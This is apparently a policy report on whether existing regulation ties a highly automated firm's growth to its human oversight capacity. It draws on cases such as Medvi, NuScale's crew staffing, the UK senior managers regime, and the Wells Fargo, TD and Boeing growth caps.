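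Hims & Hers received its FDA letter in September 2025. According to MedShadow, one of the claims at issue was "Same active ingredient as Ozempic and Wegovy", and the FDA later quoted almost the same words from medvi.io. Hims replied, PBS reported, that its materials told customers the FDA had not approved or evaluated compounded treatments. GRIP's *Telehealth platform sued for deceptive health info, and billing practices* reports that the FTC, Utah and California sued the company over billing, cancellations and the sharing of health data. BioSpace's *Hims & Hers’ Woes Compound as FDA Hits Company With Warning Letter* reports that an FDA inspector found rodents, birds and insects at a pharmacy Hims owns.

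Hims had more than 2,000 staff and still made the claim that got Medvi into trouble. This suggests the problem lies in the business model, since both companies made money by persuading people that a compounded drug was as good as the famous brand. The tablet lawsuit also supports this, because the plaintiff describes at least a dozen nearly identical websites that sold the same product through OpenLoop. However, the letters don't cover companies that complied, so they cannot show whether small firms break the rules more often than large ones, and the headcount of most recipients is unknown.

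A simple calculation also suggests that a lack of oversight capacity was not Medvi's main problem. One person spending a minute on each ad could review 5,000 ads in about 83 hours. Even if Medvi and its affiliates replaced every ad each week, two or three full-time reviewers could keep up, and a company with sales of $3 million a day could easily afford them. The reviewers would not need medical training to question a name like Professor Dongledore, and they could find the false claims on the website even faster. Medvi disclosed in its small print that people in its ads might be actors or AI portraying doctors, so it knew about the practice in general, whatever it knew about particular ads.

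Medvi's small staff explains its other problems better than it explains the ads. A larger company would probably have had somebody on duty when the website broke, and might have noticed the invented prices sooner. The small staff may also be why Medvi failed to respond to the first lawsuit, though Keeler suspects there was a settlement. But Medvi could have checked the ads and had little reason to, because they brought in customers immediately and any penalty was distant and uncertain.

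### When the harm is larger than the firm

Even if courts were quick and never missed a case, liability would also do too little to restrain a judgment-proof firm, meaning one with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Such a firm cannot lose more than it has, so it takes only as much care as it would if the harm were no bigger than its assets. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this weakness in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

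Suppose a firm has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million in harm, for example through a faulty update that gives thousands of patients the wrong dose. Better oversight would cost $300,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.2%. Expected harm would fall from $1 million a year (1% of $100 million) to $200,000, so the oversight would save society $800,000 a year, well above its cost.

The firm has assets of $5 million. If the worst happens, it loses them all and goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the other $95 million. Its expected loss is therefore $50,000 a year without the oversight and $10,000 with it. The firm would spend $300,000 to save $40,000, so an owner who cares only about money will not do it.

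The saving grows with the firm's assets until these equal the harm:

| Assets | Expected yearly loss without oversight | Expected yearly loss with oversight | Saving to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| $20 million | $200,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| $37.5 million | $375,000 | $75,000 | $300,000 |
| $100 million | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |

Liability alone gives the firm a reason to pay for oversight only if it has more than $37.5 million to lose. That threshold is the cost of oversight divided by the reduction in risk ($300,000/0.008).

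This assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays for the harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Adequate oversight then removes the firm's whole expected loss instead of four-fifths of it, and the break-even point falls to $30 million ($300,000/0.01). A negligence rule therefore gives somewhat poorer firms a reason to pay for oversight, but only if a court can tell afterwards whether the oversight was adequate. That may be difficult if the agents' own reports are the only record of what they did.

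Liability does even less to limit growth. Suppose the firm with $5 million wants to double its number of customers, which would raise the yearly chance of the $100 million harm from 1% to 2%. The expected harm rises by $1 million a year, but the firm's own expected loss rises by only $50,000. If the new customers bring in $100,000 a year in profit, the owner gains by expanding, even though the added expected harm is ten times the profit.

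The problem is likely to be common among highly automated firms. They rent their computing and AI models, and they have no factories or warehouses for a court to seize. An owner can also take the profits out every year. Courts can sometimes reverse payments made to escape a debt, but they will usually leave alone profits taken out in good faith years before anything went wrong. A firm can therefore serve far more customers every year while the money available to pay claims against it hardly changes. Economists usually propose compulsory insurance as the remedy.

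Medvi is probably not judgment-proof for harms of ordinary size. With sales of $3 million a day, it takes in $37.5 million in less than two weeks, and Gallagher has sworn that the company could pay its debts. The judgment-proof problem is therefore a poor explanation of its conduct so far, and the chance of having to pay at all is a better one.

Suppose that victims collect damages only one time in four, because they do not notice the harm, do not sue or cannot show which company caused it. The oversight then saves a firm only $200,000 a year (a quarter of $800,000), even if the firm could pay the full $100 million. That is less than the oversight costs, so fear of lawsuits would not lead any firm to buy it. Courts can correct for this by awarding more than the actual loss. The $1,000 per email in the spam case works this way, since hardly anyone would sue over the few seconds it takes to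 delete a message.

Penalties can also be too low. The FTC charged NextMed, another seller of GLP-1 programmes, with making deceptive claims about prices and weight loss and using fake reviews. According to Kelley Drye's *The FTC Takes a ShOt at Telehealth Program for Allegedly Deceptive Pricing*, the company and its principals settled for $150,000 and accepted restrictions on future conduct. That is half the cost of one year of oversight in the example.

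### What else an owner can lose

Regulators and creditors can pursue the personal assets of the people who run a company as well as the company's own. The FTC complaint against NextMed also names two of its executives as individuals. The Justice Department's *United States Sues Telehealth Providers and Executives for Unfair and Deceptive Conduct* announces a similar case against the telehealth companies Cerebral and Zealthy and several of their current or former executives. Personal liability is well suited to a highly automated firm because there is little doubt about who was in charge. But it puts only the owner's own assets at risk in addition to the firm's. If the owner of the firm with $5 million has another $10 million, the oversight saves the owner and the firm a combined $120,000 a year, still much less than $300,000.

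Gallagher's guarantee to the marketing affiliate had the same effect. A business partner that is owed large sums can protect itself by insisting on a guarantee before it signs, but patients who order tablets online and people who receive spam cannot demand one.

An order to stop trading can deter an owner more than damages, because it takes away future profits as well as present assets. Suppose the firm with $5 million expects another $40 million in profits over the coming years, and a regulator would certainly close it if the harm occurred. The owner would then lose $45 million. Oversight that lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points is therefore worth $360,000 a year to the owner, more than the $300,000 it costs.

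Hims responded quickly to a threat of this kind. In early February 2026 it launched a compounded semaglutide pill as an alternative to the Wegovy pill. Mondaq reports that within a day the FDA announced it would act against the mass marketing of such products, and Novo Nordisk, which makes Wegovy, threatened legal action. Hims withdrew the pill on February 7. The effect of the FDA's announcement cannot be separated from that of Novo Nordisk's threat, but Hims had a large business to lose and gave up one new product to protect it.

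The threat of closure restrains a firm less if the firm does not expect to last. If the owner thinks a rule change will end the business within a year, being shut down sooner takes away little, and the owner does best to sell as much as possible in the meantime. Sellers of compounded GLP-1 drugs have been in roughly this position since the shortages ended.

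## Which existing rules tie what a firm may do to the people it has?

Lawsuits and penalties come after the harm, and a firm with few assets can largely ignore them. Regulators in some industries act earlier, by requiring a firm such as a fund manager, an airline or a nuclear plant operator to have certain people in place before it opens and for as long as it operates. Most of these rules have nothing to do with AI, but they would apply to a highly automated firm in the same industry, and several would prevent it from running with one employee.

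### Minimum numbers of people

The simplest kind of rule sets a minimum number of people. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/927* (2024) requires at least two people to decide how the manager of an alternative investment fund, such as a hedge fund or private equity fund, conducts its business. Both must work for the manager full time, live in the EU and have enough experience with the fund's strategy. The AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, counts 36 hours a week as full time. It applies the rule to both new and existing managers, and to managers of UCITS, the funds that ordinary Europeans usually buy. A solo founder therefore cannot run such a company in the EU, even with very capable AI agents.

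The minimum does not rise with size, so a manager with €200 million and one with €20 billion both need at least two people. The preamble to the directive notes that larger or more complex managers may need more, which leaves the judgment to national regulators. Applications help them judge, because each comes close to describing the applicant's oversight capacity. The applicant must report how much time each senior person will spend on each responsibility, what staff and technology will support them, and how the company will monitor any work it hands to outside firms.

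Ireland had put the directive into national law by May 2026, according to Mondaq (2026), but its central bank already expected more. In 2020 it told all fund management companies to have the equivalent of at least three full-time employees, each senior enough for the role. This minimum is a supervisory expectation, not a statutory requirement, and the Central Bank of Ireland (2020) said in a follow-up letter that three would be enough only for the smallest and simplest companies.

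Many funds that had managed themselves then handed the job to an outside management company, according to the law firm Dillon Eustace. They met the minimum by sharing that company's staff. This may well have improved their oversight, since a specialist can afford better systems, but a few people can end up answering for a great many funds. For the Central Bank of Ireland's *Review of delegation in the Irish funds sector* (2026), inspectors visited 21 management companies with about 3,000 funds between them, an average of more than 140 each. The review found that oversight was generally good, but that some of the people in charge had too many roles or too little seniority, and that some companies relied on reports from the firms they were supposed to be checking. The owner of a highly automated firm who reads only the agents' own reports has the same problem.

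In the US Code of Federal Regulations, the section *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* requires larger airlines to have a full-time director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot, director of maintenance and chief inspector. An airline must list their names in its manual and report any vacancy within 10 days. Having both a director of maintenance and a chief inspector is a form of separation of duties (the rule that no single person or system may both start and approve an important action), because the manager responsible for repairs is not the one responsible for inspecting them.

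The Federal Aviation Administration can accept fewer managers if an airline shows that it will still operate with the highest degree of safety. The airline must base its case on its kind of operation, its aircraft or the area it flies in. Better software is not one of these grounds, though an airline might argue that the software changes its kind of operation.

A rule that requires a minimum number of people imposes a fixed cost, so it is hardest on the smallest firms. Once a firm can afford the salaries, the rule does not limit its growth.

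### Ratios

Rules that limit how many people one professional may supervise keep applying as a firm grows. In Texas, a physician may delegate prescribing to at most seven full-time nurse practitioners and physician assistants, with exceptions for hospitals and for practices that serve areas short of doctors. A telehealth company with 70 such prescribers needs ten physicians, and one with 140 needs twenty. Many US states also limit how many technicians a pharmacist may supervise. These rules affect the medical groups and pharmacies that fill orders for a company like Medvi. Medvi only finds the customers, so it can grow as long as its suppliers keep hiring.

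The Texas ratio limits how many people a physician supervises, which used to be a reasonable measure of how much work the physician oversaw. If each of the 70 prescribers sees 20 patients a day, each physician is responsible for 140 patients. If software lets the prescribers see 60 patients a day, each physician is responsible for 420, and the company still complies. An agent that drafted the prescriptions would not count towards the limit.

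The ratio for nuclear plants avoids this problem because it is set per reactor. A conventional US plant must have a licensed operator at the controls for every reactor that contains fuel, and other licensed staff on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted these numbers in 1983, in response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Before the accident, a plant needed only one operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) acknowledges that the 1983 numbers suit large conventional reactors and could be too high or too low for other designs.

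### How NuScale justified a smaller crew

NuScale Power designs small reactors, and its original plant design ran up to 12 of them from one control room. The usual rule would have required as many as 12 operators at the controls, and the NRC's staffing table did not cover more than two reactors in one room. NuScale first proposed a crew of six and later reduced it to three. It also wanted to drop the shift technical advisor, an engineer who helps the crew work out what is going wrong in an accident.

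To justify the smaller crew, NuScale Power had crews of three work through three emergencies in a simulator of the 12-reactor plant, as described in its *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021), which includes the NRC's evaluation. In the first, a reactor core was damaged. In the second, one reactor had a severe accident while other things went wrong at another. The third affected all the reactors at once, and the crew had to shut them down by hand. NuScale also made some of the automation fail. The operators' 30 hours of simulator training had covered only three of the 20 events in the test.

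NuScale measured whether the crews finished each task in time, whether they understood the state of the plant, and how heavy their workload was. It assessed workload with a standard NASA questionnaire and other measures. The crews finished every time-limited task with time to spare. They left only one task undone, an administrative one with no deadline, because they had to attend to a reactor.

NuScale ran the test itself, but the NRC's staff watched recordings of every trial and questioned the company about the method. They pointed out, for example, that all three operators had been in the room from the start, although the plan allows one of them to be elsewhere on the site. NuScale answered that the crew would have ample time to respond. The NRC accepted this because two operators could easily do all the essential tasks.

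Three people are enough mainly because they have so little to do. According to the NRC's *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (2021), automatic systems keep each reactor safe for at least 72 hours without operator action, even if some equipment fails. In the accidents the plant is designed to withstand, the operators do not have to do anything. In rarer and more severe accidents, only two actions are important, and one operator can carry out either from the control room. The NRC made these features conditions of its approval, so a plant that lacked them would need a new assessment. The approval did not change the general rule, so a plant that wants to use the three-person crew still has to apply for an exemption, though it can cite the test as evidence.

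The NRC required nuclear plants to have a shift technical advisor from January 1980, as a stopgap until crews were better qualified and control rooms better designed. Both improved, but the NRC never specified how much improvement would be enough, and in 2021 every operating US reactor still had an advisor. The NRC staff first approved a plan without one for NuScale. A growth condition can likewise become a size cap that lasts for decades if the regulator does not say in advance what a firm must show to expand.

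Since then, the NRC has made NuScale's approach available to new plants generally. Under *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, an applicant for the new type of licence proposes its own staffing plan. If the plant depends on its operators to handle accidents, the applicant must support the staffing numbers with an analysis of the operators' work. Once the NRC approves the plan, the plant must keep the staff it describes. The NRC's 2026 guidance also covers applicants that want to run reactors at several sites from one control room or have their engineers give advice from elsewhere.

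The new rules also create a category for "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, which can deal with accidents without help from their operators. The NRC gives these plants more freedom over staffing, so they can have smaller crews, but it still requires enough people to monitor the reactors and take responsibility for them at all times. A licensed person must also be able to shut a reactor down immediately from wherever they are working.

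A highly automated firm could take a similar test. A regulator might feed a copy of a payment company's systems a faulty model update and a flood of complaints on the same afternoon, and see how long its two employees took to find the problem and stop the agents. A pass would become outdated much sooner than NuScale's, because a software firm can replace its AI model and double its customers within a few months, while a reactor design stays the same for years. Few firms have anything like NuScale's 72 hours, but a company that held large payments for three days before sending them would give its employees more time to catch mistakes, and might be able to show that two people were enough.

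### Accountable persons

Other rules let a firm decide how many staff it has but hold a named person responsible for what it does. The best-known example is the UK's Senior Managers regime, which covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms. A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start the role, and the firm must set out in writing what they are responsible for. If the firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

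A 2023 case gives some idea of what "reasonable steps" means when someone else does the work. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system that a related company had built and ran, and many of them could not get into their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, partly because he had not made sure that the bank got enough evidence that this supplier was ready. An owner who accepts an agent's statement that a new feature is safe to release takes a similar risk.

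The regime also applies to decisions made with AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including this regime. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need about the AI they are responsible for. Captive International's *AI governance challenge ahead, warns Davies* (2026) summarises a white paper by Davies, a company that sells services to insurers. In the white paper, Davies argues that existing rules already cover AI agents, and that a firm must keep monitoring an agent after release rather than rely on a single test beforehand. Davies stands to gain if insurers are worried, but the advice is sensible.

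If the subscription company in the earlier example were a financial firm, nobody could reasonably expect its owner to read all 2,000 refund decisions a day. Spending limits, alerts and random samples might count as reasonable steps, but trusting the agent's own summary probably would not. An owner who is unsure whether the controls would satisfy a regulator has a personal reason to keep the volume down. The regime can slow growth this way without setting a numerical limit, provided owners believe the regulator will check the controls.

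The UK's senior managers regime probably does less at a one-person firm than at a large bank, where written responsibilities are meant to stop managers from claiming that a failure was someone else's job. A sole owner has nobody else to blame. The FCA also lets one person hold several senior roles, so the person who runs a small firm may also oversee its compliance. Ireland may soon have more evidence on how such a regime works in companies with few staff, because its central bank is considering applying a similar one to the funds sector.

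### An AI law firm with solicitors who answer for it

Garfield, an English law firm, is an example of how a firm can combine automation with accountable persons. The Solicitors Regulation Authority announced in May 2025 that it had authorised the firm, which uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The software can guide a client from the first reminder letter to the trial.

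The regulator approved Garfield with several safeguards. The system may not suggest case law, because language models sometimes invent cases, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces. Like all law firms in England and Wales, Garfield must also have professional indemnity insurance, so that clients can claim for money they lose through its mistakes.

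These safeguards limit what the AI may do, but the regulator did not announce a limit on the number of clients. As the number of claims grows, the firm must hire more solicitors or let them check a smaller share of them. Checking a sample may be enough for simple debts, where the main facts are an invoice and a due date, and the client has also seen the claim. But the solicitors remain liable for claims they have not read.

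The EU's AI Act contains a more general duty of human oversight. A firm that uses a high-risk AI system, for instance to decide who gets a loan or a job, must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. The Act specifies how many people are needed in only one case. When a system identifies somebody from a distance by their face or other physical features, at least two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

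*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act's oversight duty is a poor fit for agents, which are built to work largely without people. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk category, so the duty may not apply to them. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, a highly automated firm in Europe is more likely to face a staffing requirement under its own industry's rules than under the AI Act.

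### Does a company need a human at all?

Outside licensed industries, company law requires very few people. A British company needs at least one human director. In Delaware, where many US startups incorporate, a corporation's board can have a single member, who must be human. Neither rule requires a company to add directors, or its director to supervise more, as its customer base grows.

Limited liability companies (LLCs), a common form for small US businesses, are more flexible because they have members instead of shareholders and do not need a board. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that this flexibility would allow a company with no people in it. Someone would set up an LLC, write an operating agreement that bound the company to follow the decisions of software, and then resign as its only member. If the company survived the resignation, the software would in effect control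 a legal entity that could own property and sign contracts.

The weak point is that many LLC statutes require a company to dissolve after its last member leaves unless it gains a new one within a certain time, often 90 days. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this requirement under some statutes. Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, doubt that courts would accept that reading, because legislators wrote the statutes for businesses owned by people. Courts have not settled the question, and a founder who wants to keep the profits has little reason to test it. Polsia and Medvi each have an owner who is easy to find.

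*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) considers a more practical way a business could lose its owner. Its example is a newsletter that software writes, sends out and charges for. If the record of who owns it disappeared, the newsletter could carry on as before and its profits might go untaxed. Fagan suggests that the law should give such a business to the first person who takes control of it, with a bounty if it is not worth enough to attract anyone. There would then be someone to tax and sue. But the new owner might not understand the business, and might have less capacity to oversee a large automated operation than the founder did.

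Fagan treats full automation as possible for certain tasks and acknowledges that no corporation has yet eliminated its managers' discretion. An ownerless firm would struggle in any industry where a regulator must approve named people. It could more easily sell ordinary software or newsletters, where nobody asks for named people.

### Rules that exempt firms with few employees

Some laws instead make it an advantage to have few employees. In the US, the main federal law against discrimination at work applies only to employers with at least 15 employees. Employers with at least 50 generally have to allow unpaid family and medical leave, and to offer full-time staff health insurance or risk a penalty. These thresholds make sense for laws that protect workers, because a firm with fewer employees has fewer people it could mistreat.

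Headcount is a much poorer guide when a law protects customers. As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI Act covered systems that help decide who gets things like a loan, a job or a home. It exempted firms with fewer than 50 full-time employees from running a risk-management programme and assessing the effects of a system they used, as long as they did not train it on their own data and met some other conditions. Colorado postponed the law before it took effect. Under the original exemption, a lender with two employees whose agents decided 50,000 applications a day could have avoided duties that would have applied to a lender with 60 employees and 500 applications a day.

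An exemption based on headcount can work if each person can do only a limited amount of work. The US federal regulation *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 135 of this chapter* requires small air carriers to have three managers, but exempts a carrier that uses only one pilot. One pilot can fly only one aircraft at a time, so the business is certain to be small. By contrast, having only two employees doesn't limit how many applications the lender's agents can decide.

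The EU's general definition of a small firm looks better suited to automation because it also includes financial limits. A small firm must have fewer than 50 employees and either annual turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million, so a firm can exceed one of the two financial limits and still count as small.

Suppose a European company has two employees, €100 million in sales and €8 million in assets, because it rents its computing and pays out its profits every year. It is legally a small firm because its headcount and assets are low enough, even though its sales are far above the turnover limit. For many violations of the AI Act, the maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is whichever is lower. The company with two employees could therefore be fined at most €3 million, while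 a competitor with the same sales and 300 employees could be fined up to €15 million.

The definition would exclude such a company if small firms had to stay below both financial limits. Even then, a free service that makes millions of decisions may have hardly any turnover. Only a threshold based on activity, such as the number of customers or transactions, would reliably include it.

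## How have regulators held back growth until oversight caught up?

Some regulators have forbidden a firm to hold more assets or build more aircraft until its controls improved. The best-documented case is Wells Fargo, a US bank that spent more than seven years under a size cap. The bank had well over 200,000 employees and was far from highly automated, but the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, imposed the cap because the bank had outgrown its managers' ability to oversee it.

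### Wells Fargo

Between 2002 and 2016, Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, to meet sales targets. In *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the Federal Reserve blamed a strategy that put growth first. The bank had no effective system that covered all its main risks, so news of serious problems did not reach the board as it should have.

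The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The bank could still take deposits and make loans within that limit. A bank's assets are mostly loans, securities and cash. Deposits are money the bank owes, but they also bring in cash, so a new $1 billion deposit adds $1 billion to assets unless the bank reduces its other assets. The limit applied to average assets over two consecutive quarters, so Wells Fargo could hold $1.97 trillion in one quarter if it held no more than $1.93 trillion in the quarters before and after.

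The order gave the bank 60 days to submit two plans. In the first, the directors had to explain how they would keep the bank's strategy within its "risk management capacity", which is close to what this report means by oversight capacity. They also had to provide for a risk department that had enough expert staff, was independent of the businesses it monitored and could report directly to the board. The second plan covered day-to-day risk control, such as testing whether safeguards worked and compensating customers the bank had harmed.

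The Fed would lift the cap once it had accepted both plans, Wells Fargo had put them into practice, and outside experts had reviewed the result. The bank chose and hired the experts, but the Fed had to approve them and the scope of their work. The rest of the order would stay in force until a second outside review had assessed whether the improvements worked and would last.

Tim Sloan, Wells Fargo's chief executive at the time, hoped to satisfy the Fed by September 30, 2018, less than eight months after the order. American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* reports that he moved the date to early 2019 and then past the end of that year. He stepped down in March 2019, and the bank stopped making predictions. The Fed lifted the cap on June 3, 2025. It said it had reviewed the outside assessments and made its own (Federal Reserve, 2025). The other requirements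 lasted until March 5, 2026, when the Fed ended the order after the second review (Federal Reserve, 2026).

### Did the cap cause the repairs?

The cap gave Wells Fargo a strong reason to fix its controls because, unlike a one-time fine, it cost the bank more the longer it lasted. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020) estimated the lost profit at about $4 billion over the first two and a half years, or $1.6 billion a year. This assumes the bank would otherwise have grown as fast and as profitably as its competitors. Charlie Scharf, who became chief executive in October 2019, told investors that he spent more than half his time on fixing the controls.

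But for the first two years the cap achieved little. Bloomberg reported that the Fed rejected the bank's first plan and was still waiting for a new one in August 2020. The Democratic majority staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2020) found that the board had not ensured the bank had managers with enough compliance expertise, and that the bank had handed this work to outside consultants. The committee's Republican staff were also critical. They wrote in their report that Sloan's strategy failed and that he and his team had given the board and Congress far too optimistic a picture.

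Progress seems to have come mainly under Scharf, who brought in a new leadership team. Years of scandal contributed to the change of management, and the cap may have too. Wells Fargo also had to satisfy other regulators, whose orders included no asset cap. Banking Dive counted 13 orders that regulators had closed under Scharf by June 2025, before the Fed acted. No similar bank had the same problems without a cap, so nobody can say how much the cap sped up the repairs.

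The cap's pressure also varied with the economy. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually* quotes Scharf, about six years into the cap, as saying it was "not a material limitation" at the time, given trends in deposits and loan demand. The bank carried on with the repairs anyway. In *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2025), Barr, who had until recently led the Fed's supervision of banks, credited the result to focused management, a strong board and strict supervision. This suggests that a cap works best as support for supervisors already pressing for change, and that it cannot make up for managers who are unable to make those changes.

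The evidence that the cap held the bank back during the repairs is much stronger. *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, an analysis by the trade publication Risk.net, found that other large US banks increased their assets by between 18.5% and 141.8% from the end of 2017 to early 2025, while Wells Fargo's barely moved. If it had grown as fast as the slowest of them, it would have had about $360 billion more in assets. *Wells Fargo posts fastest assets growth among US G-Sibs* found that by the end of 2025, after the cap was lifted, the bank had $2.15 trillion in assets and was growing faster than any of the other seven largest US banks.

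It is harder to tell whether oversight had caught up by then. The Fed's board was unanimous, but Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the bank had kept breaking the law and that there was no evidence it had changed. Examination reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot settle the question. David Zaring, a professor at the Wharton School, had already called the Fed's handling of the cap "problematically untransparent". He also pointed out that good risk management is a matter of judgement, so a regulator could use the same reasoning against any bank at any time.

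### What the cap cost customers

The cap limited Wells Fargo's size but let the bank decide which customers to turn away. Siddharth Vij, a finance professor at the University of Georgia, told Muccigrosso (2025), in *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*, that the bank kept household deposits and gave up those of large companies. He and a co-author estimated that the bank lost 2.2% of all US bank deposits because of the cap, and that much of this money went to regional banks. Most of these customers probably faced only the inconvenience of moving their money.

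During the pandemic, however, many customers needed help quickly. In early April 2020, Wells Fargo told small businesses that it would limit applications for emergency government-backed loans because of the Fed's cap on its assets. Days later the Fed allowed the bank to lend past the cap, as Dodd Frank Update's *Fed allows Wells to expand lending past cap limits* (2020) reports. The relief applied only to growth from two emergency lending programmes, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Wells Fargo & Co. Receives Temporary Limited Relief From Asset Cap Restriction* (2020). A cap therefore needs someone with the authority to make narrow exceptions within days.

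The asset cap also did not stop the bank from harming its existing customers. Regulators fined it $250 million in September 2021 over continuing problems with mortgages, and in December 2022 it agreed to a $3.7 billion settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, partly over older conduct. The bureau's director, Rohit Chopra, complained that new products and other efforts to raise profits had delayed needed fixes. The Fed had capped the bank's assets but had not required it to get approval for new products.

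Chris Kotowski, an analyst at the investment bank Oppenheimer, called the cap "absurd" because it treated all assets alike. A bank might hold $10 billion in government bonds that earn $50 million a year and $10 billion in credit card loans that earn $500 million. Both count equally toward the cap, so the bank would sell the bonds first, although they are much safer. Similarly, if a regulator capped the number of transactions a highly automated firm could handle, the firm would be tempted to drop the small ones and keep those where a mistake would be most expensive.

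### TD Bank

In October 2024 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, capped the size of the two US retail banks of the Canadian group TD. TD had pleaded guilty to failures in its controls against money laundering, and US authorities imposed more than $3 billion in penalties. Michael Hsu, the OCC's acting head, blamed TD's "persistent prioritization of growth over controls", which had let employees help launder hundreds of millions of dollars (OCC, 2024).

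The cap limits the two banks' combined assets to their level on September 30, 2024, about $434 billion. The OCC's *Fact Sheet* (2024) describes several conditions that the Fed's order on Wells Fargo did not have. TD needs the OCC's consent to open a branch, enter a new market or add a risky product. Before TD pays a dividend, its board must justify how much the bank is spending on repairs. If TD misses the agreed deadlines, the OCC can make it shrink by up to 7%, or about $30 billion, and by up to another 7% for each further year of delay. A similar penalty would have made it harder for Sloan to keep missing deadlines at Wells Fargo.

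TD voluntarily shrank its US business. By July 2025 it had reduced its US assets to $386 billion by selling securities and letting loans run off, according to American Banker's *TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap*. This left it room to grow by 12% in more promising lines of business before reaching the cap. TD still has to repair its controls, but the cap probably puts less pressure on it than Wells Fargo's cap did when deposits surged during the pandemic.

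The cap was still in force in 2026, according to American Banker's *Strong U.S. results drive bottom line growth for TD*. It lasts as long as the OCC's order does. The Canadian Press' *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank as it reports* (2026) reports that TD spent $561 million on the repairs this year and expects to spend $350 million to $400 million next year. TD's management plans to finish its own part of the work in 2027. The bank also wants to open 100 new US branches by the end of 2028, if regulators agree.

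### Boeing

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then limited Boeing to 38 planes of this type a month. Output fell well below that number later in the year, as Fortune (2025) reported, so the limit cannot have kept production down then, but it did restrict Boeing once the company was ready to build more.

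The FAA has let Boeing increase 737 production in small steps. It raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines. Boeing tested its production system at 47 a month before the final FAA review for the next increase, according to AviationPros. It passed that review in May 2026. Boeing predicted in *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026) that its factories would reach the new rate within a couple of months. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, was comfortable with the increase and expected more to follow.

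AirInsight's *737 MAX* (2026) says the FAA had already dropped the numerical limit in March 2026 and begun to judge Boeing by its performance. Other reports describe successive approvals. In either case, Boeing went through an FAA review in May before it increased production, so the FAA seems to have kept a condition on growth whether or not it had dropped the cap.

The FAA used a second test that would suit an automated firm well. Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it, and the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue these for the 737 MAX and the 787. In September 2025 it let Boeing's staff issue some of them again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. Over the next eight months, the FAA (2026) found comparable quality problems in Boeing's weeks and the inspectors' weeks. It returned the task of issuing certificates to Boeing on July 20, 2026, and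 continues to inspect and audit.

A regulator could test an AI checker in the same way, without needing to understand how it works. Suppose outside reviewers and a firm's own checker check refunds in alternate weeks, and the cases are similar. If the reviewers find 80 wrong refunds in 10,000 and the checker finds 20, the checker is missing most of the errors and the firm should not grow yet.

### Limits set before anything goes wrong

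Regulators limited the growth of Wells Fargo, TD and Boeing when the companies were already large. Other limits apply to new technology from the start, when nobody yet knows how safe it is.

US vehicle safety standards were written for vehicles with human drivers and require equipment such as mirrors. A manufacturer can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for a temporary exemption. Congress capped the kinds of exemption that makers of driverless vehicles usually seek at 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any 12 months. In 2020 the agency granted the first exemption for a driverless vehicle, which let Nuro build up to 5,000 delivery robots over two years without mirrors or a conventional windscreen.

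Only Congress can change this size cap. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2017 to raise it in stages to 100,000, but the Senate never did. The cap also misses much of the risk it might seem to address. Waymo had about 3,000 driverless taxis by the end of 2025 without needing an exemption, because it adds its equipment to ordinary cars that meet the standards. The law therefore doesn't limit how many vehicles software may drive, as long as each has a steering wheel and mirrors.

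The FAA took a more flexible approach in August 2025, when it proposed Part 108, a rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Under the proposal, a delivery company could operate up to 100 drones with a permit, which would be relatively quick to get. Companies that spray crops or survey land could operate up to 25. To fly more, a company would need a certificate, which has no fixed fleet limit. The FAA would examine certificate applicants more closely and require them to have a formal system for finding and managing safety risks. A small company could start without the full cost of these controls, but would have to build them before it outgrew the permit.

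A threshold of this kind also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Banks have bunched below the asset levels at which stricter rules begin. If the extra controls are expensive, a delivery company might stop at 100 drones or try to divide its fleet between two companies, because adding one more drone would trigger the full cost of the controls.

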